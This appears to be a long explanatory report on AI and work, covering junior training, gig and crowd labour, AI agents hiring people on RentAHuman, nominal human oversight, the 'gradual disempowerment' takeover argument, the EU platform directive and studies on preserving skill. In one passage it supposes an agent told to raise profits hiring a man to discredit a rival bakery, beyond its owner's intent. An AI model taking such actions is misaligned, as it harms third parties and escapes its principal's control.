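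Every beginner still has a job, and total output rises, because machines do the routine work better and more experts can run projects. But the average beginner learns from a less skilled expert than before and becomes a worse teacher in turn. The best methods spread more slowly, so the economy grows more slowly in later years. Ide shows that this can leave people worse off overall, counting present and future generations.

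Beginners could in principle prevent the harm by accepting lower wages so that the best experts keep them on. But some beginners already work for almost nothing, and wages can't fall below zero. The experts therefore ignore part of what their teaching is worth to the beginners and to everyone the beginners will later teach. This is another learning externality, but it arises even if no one becomes lazier, so it doesn't depend on the elasticity of effort.

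Automation could also have the opposite effect if it saves the best experts enough time to run more projects at once and teach more beginners in total. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful case better, because junior workers have done worse than senior ones in the jobs most exposed to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs at 19% below that of their peers. But employment figures don't show who is teaching whom, and Ide says there is little direct evidence of beginners moving to worse teachers.

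Ide's assumption that beginners end up exactly as good as their teachers is also unrealistic, though he reports relaxing it in an extension. Good teaching at work does seem to matter. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of engineers at a large American company. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code, but other companies were also more likely to hire them away. This gives the company a reason to train them less, because a rival may get the benefit.

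Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are more worried about who will check the machines. They argue that people become expert by doing routine work, so automating it now will leave fewer people able to judge AI's output later, just as that skill becomes more valuable. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Existing experts add to the problem when they record what they know as training data for AI systems that then replace them. In the translator's case, patients benefit only if someone can catch the mistakes, and she will have retired in thirty years.

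Catalini and colleagues think this outcome can be avoided, because they expect AI to let beginners practise on realistic simulated cases and become expert faster. If that works, companies could train good translators without giving them thousands of routine leaflets to translate. But if Ide is right, simulated practice won't be enough if the best people never see the beginners' work. Paying companies for each junior they employ wouldn't solve this either, because in his model the number of juniors stays the same. The money would have to go to the best experts for teaching more juniors.

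## Can a person become a computer's tool?

Whether people have become the tools of their tools, as Thoreau complained, depends on what it means to be a tool. A carpenter decides what to build and where each nail goes, and the hammer can neither refuse nor understand. Nobody is a tool as completely as a hammer is, but four questions show how close someone comes:

1. Who sets the goal of the work?
2. Who decides the steps, and how fast the person takes them?
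3. Can the person refuse without losing more than she can afford?
4. Does the person understand what the work is for?

No single test settles whether a person has become a tool. A violinist in an orchestra plays notes someone else wrote, at a speed the conductor sets, but she knows what a concert is for and could leave without going hungry. Most employees work towards goals their employer chose, so the ability to refuse probably matters most. Understanding matters too, because a courier can't refuse to carry stolen phones without knowing they are in the box.

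### Couriers and crowd workers

Food delivery is a familiar example of algorithmic management. The delivery company sets the goal, and its app offers the courier orders, times him and rates him. He knows that each trip is to bring someone a meal, but he may not know why the app offered him this order at this price. Formally, he is usually self-employed and can decline any order.

In practice, declining can be expensive. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a statement calling for laws to protect gig workers, people in the United States and a dozen other countries described waiting for orders, unpaid, for 30% to 50% of their working hours. Some said that bonuses and ratings pushed them to accept unsafe jobs. The statement also cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses,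 which comes to about €250 a week at most. For these couriers, the right to decline an order is of little use. The survey, which the medical charity Médecins du Monde helped publish, may have reached more of the worst-off couriers than a random sample would.

Not every platform worker is in this position. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), an Italian news report, cites research by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions. In that research, more than 40% of platform workers reported intrusive surveillance, limited autonomy and tasks set up like a game, so perhaps more than half did not.

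Foremen set the pace of work long before software did, but a foreman can watch only a few people at once. He can also see that it is raining, and a worker can argue with him. Software can time every minute of thousands of couriers' work for almost nothing, but it allows for rain only if a programmer included it. Warehouse software may set the pace even more tightly, though an employee with a fixed wage and sick pay can refuse an unsafe task more easily than a courier can.

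Crowd workers do small jobs that a client sends out through a website such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, often thousands at a time. The client sets the goal and writes the instructions, for example to draw a box around every pedestrian in a photograph. Workers can skip any task, but they often don't know what it is for, such as whether the boxes will be used to train the software for a car's brakes or a weapon's camera.

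Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, cite research by Gray and Suri, who call such labour "ghost work" because people are hidden inside services that look automatic. They also cite a finding by Difallah and colleagues that a small fraction of Mechanical Turk's workers complete most of its tasks. These workers probably depend on the income, so they have far more to lose by refusing work than someone who labels photos occasionally.

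### When an AI agent does the hiring

People choose the goals of crowd workers and couriers, though the workers may never meet them. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people directly. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes the process. An agent searches profiles by location, skill and hourly rate, then messages someone or posts a listing. The person does the job and uploads proof, such as a photo tagged with the time and place. The agent checks the proof and releases the payment.

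On the start-up investor Y Combinator's page about RentAHuman, Liteplo describes this as "turning humans into API's endpoints". An endpoint is an address where one program receives requests from another, so he comes close to calling people tools. Tani thinks people would love to have a bot as their boss because it won't yell at them or play office politics. This is an advantage over some human bosses, but it makes little difference to people who can't get hired.

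Within two weeks the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 publicly visible listings, some of which were for hundreds of people. The listings offered 12,049 places in total, about one for every 45 registered workers. The paper gives conflicting totals for the number of places filled, which imply a figure between roughly 100 and 300, or 0.8% to 2.4%. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no hire. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The client never accepted the application or paid.

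About a third of the listings came through channels meant for software. AI agents may have written fewer than that, because people can use those channels too, or more, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like a person. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including everyone who had used the software channels, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI agent was hiring them.

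Some listings were for help with fraud or impersonation, and a worker who accepted one could unknowingly become an accessory. Mehta and Deshkumar found that a few simple screening rules would have flagged these listings with almost no false alarms. But they wrote the rules after reading the listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.

The *WIRED* reporter Reece Rogers tried to earn money on the site. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent contacted him even though he asked for only $5 an hour. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, but heard nothing back. Then an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. Rogers could ignore the messages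 because he wasn't relying on the money. He "didn't make a single cent", according to the headline of Ars Technica's reprint of his article, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

By mid-March the site had more than 590,000 registered workers, and Tani said they had completed more than 5,500 jobs, which is fewer than one job for every 100 workers. Liteplo claims that the company reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. Becher reports that clients paid the site a cut of each job, while workers could buy a verified account for $9.99 a month. Recurring revenue normally comes from subscriptions, so if Liteplo's figure is right, much of the early income may have come from about 2,000 people hoping to be hired.

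Growth has since slowed. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a legal commentary published in July, reported more than 776,000 sign-ups. In early December the site's homepage, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, claimed more than 787,000 profiles but gave no number of paid jobs. The site now invites people as well as agents to post tasks, and they can choose whether to let an AI agent pick the worker. This suggests that the company doesn't expect agents to provide most of the demand.

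RentAHuman's workers can easily refuse jobs, since hardly anyone could live on what the site pays. But they know less than a courier does about who they are working for and why. If AI agents became a major source of work, people would come to depend on the income while still knowing little about the work's purpose, and they would be much closer to being tools.

### The person who signs off

Companies often answer worries about automated decisions by promising that a person approves each one. That person can still become the computer's tool if she has the power to stop it but little practical chance to use that power. Suppose a delivery company's software proposes closing 200 couriers' accounts a day, and one employee has to approve each closure. In an eight-hour day, she has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. Approving takes one click, while overruling the software means writing a justification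 that her manager may question. If she sees only the software's conclusion, she also has nothing to base a refusal on.

Her oversight is then nominal, because she has the authority to stop a decision but lacks the time, information, skill or job security to use it. The software determines what she looks at and how fast. The company gets a signature, and someone to blame if a court later finds that a closure was wrong. Unlike a courier, who sees that the dinner arrived, she will seldom find out whether the accounts she closed belonged to cheats.

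A high approval rate can't show whether human oversight is nominal. The tutors in the British classroom trial, who changed few of the AI's messages, may have found them good or may have stopped reading closely. If the delivery company's software is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer approves 95, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing about how carefully a company reviews its software's decisions from a reported approval rate of 97%.

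A better check is to mix in cases that are known to be wrong. The reviewer is really overseeing the software if she catches 18 out of 20, but not if she catches two. She can fail this check without being lazy. Most of the airline pilots in the simulator study followed a false altimeter even after noticing the problem, though they had every reason to try. A reviewer who has lost the skill to judge the software's work, or never had it, will fail however much time she has.

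### Is there always a person behind the machine?

One could reply that all these people are tools of other people, and that the computer is only a means of directing them. The courier serves the delivery company's shareholders, the crowd worker serves a client, and the reviewer serves her employer. JURIST notes that an agent on RentAHuman usually works for a company or a developer who connected it to the site. Becher reports that Rogers found human founders micromanaging the supposedly autonomous bots to promote their start-ups.

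The reply is right about nearly all of today's cases, and this matters because a courier can sue a company, join a union against it or vote for a law that restrains it, but can't do any of this to an app. Companies may also find it convenient when people blame "the algorithm" for a rule that a manager chose.

This reply becomes less convincing as people's instructions to machines become more general. If a baker tells an agent to order 20 kilos of flour, she has set the goal and left the agent only a few trivial steps. If she tells it to raise her profits, it might hire a man to stand outside a rival bakery with leaflets about the rival's hygiene rating. She is still responsible, as a dog's owner is when it bites someone, but she didn't choose the leaflets and might be horrified to learn of them. The man's instructions came from the agent, so in his case the reply is true only in a limited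 sense.

RentAHuman offers little evidence that this has happened. Mehta and Deshkumar describe an account linked to a coding assistant that posted software jobs, perhaps without the programmer's knowledge. Another account offered $90 for a robot shell design, in a listing that included the sentence "I need a body". They think the timing and detail suggest that software wrote these listings, but they can't rule out a person behind them. An account's owner could also have posted such a listing as a joke.

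AI companies offer better evidence because they have handed over more complex work and published figures about it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. The company classes this as work under human supervision, and it used its own models to produce the ratings, which could be too high or too low. The same month, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that "people still set our research priorities".

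Anthropic's figure is mostly about who decides the steps, while OpenAI's statement is about who sets the goal. If both are accurate, people in these companies still choose the goals, and machines choose a fast-growing share of the steps. The researchers who supervise this work are in a similar position to the employee who approves account closures, though they know their field far better and risk much less by refusing. Neither company's figures show how often researchers reject what an AI system proposes, or how often those rejections are correct.

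People can also set priorities without fully controlling them. If AI systems run the experiments and write up the results, managers will choose between options that the systems selected and described. Government ministers have the same problem with their officials' briefing papers, and they cope partly by asking someone outside the department. Research managers can ask outsiders only while there are people who understand the work without relying on the same AI.

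Computers can also do a much larger share of the work without people losing control. One decision about which kind of model to build may matter more than a thousand experiments, so people could lead only a tenth of the work and still decide everything important. They could also lead three-quarters of it while approving whatever direction the system recommends.

### When people are no longer needed

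*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if no AI system ever disobeyed anyone. Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people's interests, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people's work and thought, so they have to keep people fed, educated and fairly willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this dependence because it has always existed.

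People can buy coffee, for example, because thousands of others, mostly acting out of self-interest, grow it, ship it and serve it. Consumers have money to spend mainly because they too do useful work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't. Less money will then go to workers, and the economy will respond less to what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needs. Companies that gain from these changes can speed them up by using their money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that human overseers could stop the process, because the AI systems' work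 would be too fast, large and complex to follow.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain well off through shares or government payments, but most economic activity serves purposes that have little to do with them. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. The researchers say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. They made the same case in *Position* (2025), a version for a leading machine-learning conference.

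This worry differs from Thoreau's because a tool is useful to someone, and here people might not be. Tractors replaced farm horses rather than using them, and farmers stopped keeping most of the horses. People in the milder outcome might do well on all four tests, since nobody would assign them steps and they could refuse anything they liked, but refusing would no longer change much. A courier who goes on strike has some power because the company needs couriers. The gradual disempowerment argument is about people losing the limited protection that comes from being needed.

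Some critics expect income from ownership to replace wages. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive and that AI could remove this constraint. A reply to these notes, *Also very rough response*, sums up their economic objections as "everyone owns index funds" and "state taxes AIs". If people own shares in companies that profit from AI, or receive part of the tax on those profits, they can keep spending, and businesses will keep competing to please them.

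This would prevent poverty for as long as it lasted, but many people own no shares, and governments enforce both property rights and taxes, so the question is whether they would keep doing that for people whose work they don't need. Pensioners are an encouraging case. Most no longer work, yet politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote. But they earned their pensions by working, and today's workers support the system partly because they expect to retire. Oil-rich states are another comparison, because their governments need little tax from citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So it may matter a great deal whether people secure their share of AI's profits before they lose their economic power.

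In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues imagine a society heading for catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says the feedback in their scenario only makes things worse, while real societies also produce feedback in the other direction, such as organised resistance. He accuses them of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through. He also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause major upheaval, a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

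Jedlička is probably right that people won't lose their influence quietly. Kulveit and colleagues consider why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that pressure on one part of society spreads to the others. A later essay, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, develops the point. It argues that the economy, governments and culture would all be losing their reliance on people at the same time, so none could be counted on to rescue the others. This is a reply to critics who reasonably suggest that governments can regulate the economy, or that culture can restrain governments.

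The dispute therefore depends largely on timing. Strikes work because employers need workers, so this kind of resistance is strongest early on and weakens as machines replace people. There will be time to act if governments and armies still need people for decades after companies stop, but there may not be if they all change within a few years. The labour share of national income is worth watching because, if the argument is right, it will eventually fall towards zero. Its long stability shows that nothing like this had happened on a large scale when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, but it is weak evidence about what will happen once machines can do most jobs.

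### What the EU directive changes

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), is an example of the resistance Jedlička has in mind. It deals mainly with refusal and understanding, and leaves the goal of the work to the company. If a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law will presume that he is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees are entitled to protections such as a minimum wage and sick pay, so a courier who gains that status can better afford to turn down a dangerous delivery. According to Human Rights Watch, the European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify about one in five of their workers as self-employed. That would be more than 8 million of the EU's roughly 43 million platform workers.

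Platforms must also tell workers what their systems monitor, which data affect decisions and how much weight each factor carries. Workers can ask for an explanation of any automated decision. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data on them while they are off duty, or use data to predict whether they will join a union.

The directive is also meant to prevent oversight in name only. Only a human being may suspend or close an account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, and these people must have the training and authority to overrule the software and be protected from dismissal for doing so. The employee with 200 closures a day could then overrule the software without fearing for her job. But the directive doesn't specify how long a reviewer should spend on each case, so courts may have to decide how many reviewers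 are enough. Platforms must also give a written reason for each closure, but software can write these reasons.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on EUobserver's count. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft.

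The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays over a different directive. Some governments may be waiting for the EU to weaken the rules, as employers' groups have asked. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, told EUobserver that the delay was not especially surprising or dramatic, because several countries had elections. She was more worried that the Czech government might use the new law to cut protections for other workers.

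Other countries may follow. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8. The treaty requires platforms to disclose automated decision-making and provide human review, but only in countries that ratify it. The National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) notes that the US government voted against it and is unlikely to ratify it.

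The directive would still leave out many of the people most likely to become tools. It covers platform work performed in the EU, so someone in Nairobi who labels photographs for a German company would not be protected. It also generally excludes ordinary warehouse employees whose pace is set by software.

People hired by AI agents are a harder case. The directive places its duties on the platform, but on a site like RentAHuman the customer's agent may choose the worker, give the instructions and judge the result. A man in Madrid who accepted a job like the one Rogers was offered might have a right to ask the platform about its own systems. But the platform might know no more than he does about why the agent ordered the flower delivery.

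## Which ways of using AI preserve skill?

An employee who approves a machine's decisions can overrule it only while she can still make such decisions herself. Keeping people skilled therefore helps with both old worries, that people will become tools of computers and that depending on machines will weaken their abilities. The makers of AI assistants, their users, employers and schools can all help preserve skill. None of the measures they have tried makes the machine's advice worse, as a legal limit on AI's accuracy would. The promising ones leave people some of the thinking to do, which takes time now for a benefit that comes later, if at all.

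### Showing people what they handed over

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of discouraging people from asking a chatbot for answers. In August 2026 they gave 704 UK adults ten fraction problems to practise on, then six new ones to solve alone. Everyone saw the right answer after each practice problem. One of the five groups had no AI, and the other four had a chatbot that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only to people who asked for it.

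The four AI groups received feedback, a reward, both, or neither. After each practice problem, people who received feedback read a short note that an AI model had written from the record of their chat. The note described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding in the next problems. It did not tell them to ask for less help.

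The reward consisted of points with no cash value. Normally a correct practice answer earned 10 points no matter how people reached it. In the reward groups, a correct answer earned 10 points if they worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if the assistant gave them an intermediate result, and 1 if the assistant gave them the complete answer.

| Group | People | Practice problems where they asked for the complete answer | Correct answers in the final test |
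|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | n/a | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

The two groups with feedback averaged about 66% on the test, compared with 60% for the two AI groups without it. That is one extra correct answer for every three people. The reward had no detectable effect on answer-seeking or test scores.

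The evidence for feedback is weaker than the summary suggests. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look only for a difference in the predicted direction. This was legitimate because they had announced it in advance, but both effects of feedback would fall just short of significance on the more usual two-sided test. People with feedback also did no better than people who had never had the assistant, so at best the feedback undid some harm. Even that harm is uncertain, because the three-point gap between the AI-only group and the group without AI could easily be due to chance.

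The notes seem to have worked by interrupting a habit. Almost the same share of people asked for at least one complete answer with feedback (38%) as without it (39%). But after asking for one complete answer, people without feedback also asked for the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. The notes did not make people better at predicting their own test scores, so they may have served as a reminder, or made people feel watched, without giving them much insight into their own ability.

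The reward led people to use the assistant less for every purpose, even though they could ask for guidance without losing points. Perhaps avoiding the assistant was simpler than working out which questions would lose them points. Points worth money might work better. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, where points counted towards a cash bonus, people asked for help that lost them more points about half as often as help that lost them fewer, though that difference could be due to chance.

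Feedback takes a learner a few seconds per problem and costs the company very little. But the company has to store and analyse what each learner asked, which some people won't like. Maier and colleagues tested people straight after a short practice session, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts until the next day.

### Making people ask for the answer

The AI-only group may have done nearly as well as the group without AI because the assistant did not volunteer answers. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for a complete answer. In the fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, most people mainly used the assistant to get answers, and the instructions had invited them to ask for "hints, answers, or solutions".

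Ordinary chatbots often solve the whole problem as soon as someone pastes it in. A pupil who only wanted to know how to begin then sees the answer too, and misses the practice without having decided to skip it. If the assistant explains the idea and asks whether she wants to try the rest, she has to make that decision. Maier and colleagues cite earlier research in which a little extra physical effort made people less likely to rely on external reminders in a memory task.

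Their own experiment did not test this explanation, because all four AI groups had the same assistant, which did not answer at once. Participants also knew they would be tested without AI, and they had less reason to ask for an answer because it would appear on the screen anyway.

Some designers go further by building assistants that refuse to give solutions, like the guided tutor in the Turkish mathematics trial. Maier and colleagues cite research in which refusals discouraged weaker students and made them rely on the system more, and in which students got around the restriction. An assistant that gives the answer on request at least leaves students less reason to open a different chatbot.

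### Study modes

In 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, which takes a student through a problem with hints and questions. It consists mainly of extra instructions to the ordinary model, and the student can turn it off at any time.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the company's own randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. Some students had one of two versions of study mode, for sessions of about 40 minutes. The rest used sources such as Google and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience they scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance, and technical problems affected how long some of them studied.

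The trial compared study mode with no AI, so it can't show that study mode teaches more than ordinary ChatGPT. The Middlebury students also learned more with ordinary ChatGPT than without it. OpenAI has since developed its own measures for tracking learning over time. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses suspicion of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. The worry is fair, though OpenAI worked with the University of Tartu and Stanford University, and the measures can include ordinary exam results.

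Google has stronger results for Guided Learning, a similar mode in its Gemini assistant. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 12 schools. After eight weeks, pupils who used Guided Learning in mathematics lessons scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That conversion implies that these pupils normally gain only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, so the figure is large partly because they usually progress slowly.

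The pupils' requests for solutions also fell, from 25% of their questions in the first week to 10% in the last. But teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions, and 69% of pupils reached the target for time spent using Gemini. Ghahramani says that only about 5% typically do so when educational software is voluntary. A study mode that pupils have to choose for themselves at home will probably help much less. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most, so the tool may also have widened the gap between strong and weak pupils.

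### Trying first and asking afterwards

A learner can get much of the benefit of a study mode from an ordinary chatbot by attempting the problem before asking for help. She then practises the method and finds out which step she needs to ask about.

In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (2023), Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues had 1,200 people practise school mathematics problems with different kinds of help and then answer similar questions alone. Those who read AI-written explanations learned more than those who saw only the right answers, and the benefit was largest for people who had tried the problem before reading the explanation. In a second experiment, people learned something even from explanations that contained mistakes, though less than from correct ones.

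Trying a task before using AI takes time, and Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested the effects of having too little in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council and write an essay on whether to accept a polluting company's offer to clean up the water in return for an end to lawsuits. Everyone had the same seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy. People had either 10 or 30 minutes, with a chatbot available for the first third of that time, the last third, all or none. The essays earned points for valid arguments and for citing and judging the documents.

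| When people had the chatbot | Average essay score, 10 minutes | Average essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With ten minutes, people who had to start alone and got the chatbot at the end scored about half as much as those who started with it. With thirty minutes, those who started alone scored higher, although the differences between individual groups were small enough to be due to chance. More clearly, people who had the chatbot for all thirty minutes remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Those who worked alone first also wrote more balanced essays than people without a chatbot, apparently because some of them used it to find arguments for the other side.

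The essay scores of people who used a chatbot measure how well they wrote with help, and only the memory questions come close to testing what they retained. The experiment still explains why someone with a deadline in ten minutes ignores good advice to try without the chatbot first. That advice suits people who have time now and will need the skill later, such as a student a month before an exam.

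Most of this evidence covers a single session. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks. The students all attempted problems with AI support before being taught the subject, and were then randomly assigned to different ways of practising, including recalling the material at intervals and studying with AI however they liked. Akgun and Toker concluded that lasting learning depended on how the students organised their later practice with AI. Because every student tried the problems first, the study can't show how much of the lasting benefit came from that early attempt.

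### Practice without the machine at work

Employers often let AI handle routine cases and give people the exceptions. In *Skill decay* (Dunham, 2026), an article for human resources managers, Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi of the University of North Carolina objects that this gives the hardest cases to workers who have never solved the easy ones. He thinks companies should automate paperwork and leave people the decisions that exercise judgement. He also says that a lost skill is often gone for good. That is too pessimistic about experienced workers, because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

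An employer could reserve some routine decisions for people. Suppose software settles 95 of every 100 insurance claims, and a junior handler gets the other five. The insurer could also have her decide four routine claims a week before she sees the software's decision. At 25 minutes each, these would take about 4% of a 40-hour week. She would find out quickly when she was wrong, as Go players do when they compare their moves with a program's. The insurer would also find out where she and the software disagree, and in some of those cases the software will be wrong.

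An insurer has good reason to pay for an employee to practice without the AI assistant if it expects her to stay, but if it expects her to leave within a year, it would be training her for a rival. There is little evidence on how much practice is enough. A company could learn more by switching the assistant off for a few randomly chosen teams for an afternoon each month, which would test how well they work without it and give them practice.

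In aviation, preserving skill depends less on employers' goodwill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow. Since 2019 its rules have also required airline pilots to practise flying by hand in a simulator with unreliable airspeed readings, the situation that the crew of Air France flight 447 failed to handle. Airlines pay for the simulator time. Flying by hand on a passenger flight also adds to the crew's workload, so it suits good weather and quiet airports.

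Casner's study of airline pilots suggests that steering by hand while the computer works out the route may not be enough to preserve a pilot's skills, because steering is the skill that fades least. Crashes are too rare for accident records to show easily whether practice rules work, so regulators would have to test pilots in simulators over several years.

In medicine, the equivalent would be days without AI, which could harm patients. A doctor who does 400 colonoscopies a year, one in five of them without AI, would examine 80 patients without it. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, as the pooled trials found, about six of those patients would go home with a growth that AI would have helped to find. If AI adds nothing in ordinary practice, as other studies suggest, the days without it would do almost no harm.

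Days without AI might not preserve skill either, since the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they had many such days. For scans that can wait a few minutes, a better plan is for the doctor to record her own reading before she sees the software's. This takes longer, but every patient still gets the second opinion. Medical guidance would need stronger evidence than the Polish study, especially if it involved turning off software that helps patients.

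### Tests and rules in schools

Schools have a strong reason to test pupils without AI, because homework marks are no longer a good guide to what pupils can do. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students learning to write mathematical proofs were randomly given early or late access to two AI tools that supported their work. Those with early access got better homework marks, but the researchers detected no advantage in the next exam, which everyone sat without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* examined a mathematics platform's records covering nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Students rushed through problems when they worked unsupervised but not when supervised.

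A distant exam may not be enough to change how pupils study. The programmers learning a new library knew that a quiz would follow, and those with AI still learned less. The pupils in the Turkish and Chinese studies also had exams coming. With short tests every week or two, pupils would learn sooner that their good homework marks are misleading. A ten-minute quiz takes about 6% of three hours of weekly lessons, plus the teacher's time for marking, and it can replace some homework that is no longer worth marking.

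Governments have made different choices about AI in lessons. In 2025 China's education ministry told schools not to let primary pupils work alone with tools that generate open-ended content. Estonia is bringing AI into lessons for older pupils, and researchers are following nearly 20,000 of them, aged 16 to 18, for several months. OpenAI, a partner in the research, said in March 2026 that the work was under way but gave no results.

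The two policies are more compatible than they seem. Young children still have the most basic skills to learn, and the research on calculators suggested that children should learn to calculate by hand first. But the Chinese rule will be hard to evaluate because it covers every primary school at once, which leaves no comparison group, and because children can still use chatbots at home. It may also deprive pupils of some good teaching, if gains like those in Sierra Leone are possible for younger children.

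### Why users and sellers may prefer an assistant that teaches less

Suppose one assistant writes a student's essay in five minutes and another spends two hours helping her write it. If the essay is due tomorrow, she will probably choose the first, even if she knows the second would teach her more.

Contractor and Reyes describe this choice with a simple model. A student divides her effort between reading and writing an essay. She learns from both, and what she learns from reading also improves the essay. When AI acts as a tutor, she learns more from each hour of reading. When it writes the essay, her own work no longer improves it, so she does less of both and learns less. In the model, both uses make the task more satisfying, so neither she nor the company can tell from her enjoyment whether she is learning. The Middlebury students with access to AI enjoyed the task 11% more than the others.

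Students say they want to be made to think. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), more than half of the students' written answers said that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly. Yet *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college students in science and technology subjects in which 46% used AI as a shortcut to answers. These were different students, but the same person could easily choose a strict tutor on Sunday and want the answer late on Wednesday night. Letting students lock the strict setting until after the exam might help, though they could still open another chatbot.

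An AI company that made everyone work out answers for themselves would annoy most of its customers. Even among college-age users, only a little over a quarter of messages to ChatGPT are about learning. Someone who wants a polite email to a plumber is right to want it immediately, and the assistant can't always distinguish her from a student who is practising writing one.

The company's income also depends on people continuing to need its assistant. A subscriber who learns to write her own letters may cancel, while one who has forgotten how will probably keep paying. A company can encourage this dependence without intending to. If it tests two versions of its assistant and keeps the one that users rate more highly, it will tend to choose the version that does more of their work. Companies could correct for this by testing what users can do alone, but Tsipursky thinks most commercial evaluations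 measure little beyond performance with the tool (*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, 2026).

There are also pressures to build assistants that preserve skill. OpenAI and Google have both paid for trials that measured learning, and in *Introducing study mode* OpenAI said it planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked. Schools and education ministries buy software for pupils, so they can ask sellers for the results of a test taken a month after pupils lost the assistant. An adult who uses a chatbot for her own letters has nobody to request such evidence for her, and she may not notice her own loss of skill.

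## What can brain implants do today?

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build brain implants, partly so that people can keep up with AI. A *brain-computer interface* turns brain signals into computer commands or delivers signals to the brain. A brain implant is an interface that a surgeon puts in place. Nearly everyone who has one of the new implants is paralysed or seriously ill, and the implant replaces something they lost, such as their voice or the ability to use a mouse.

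### From electrode to command

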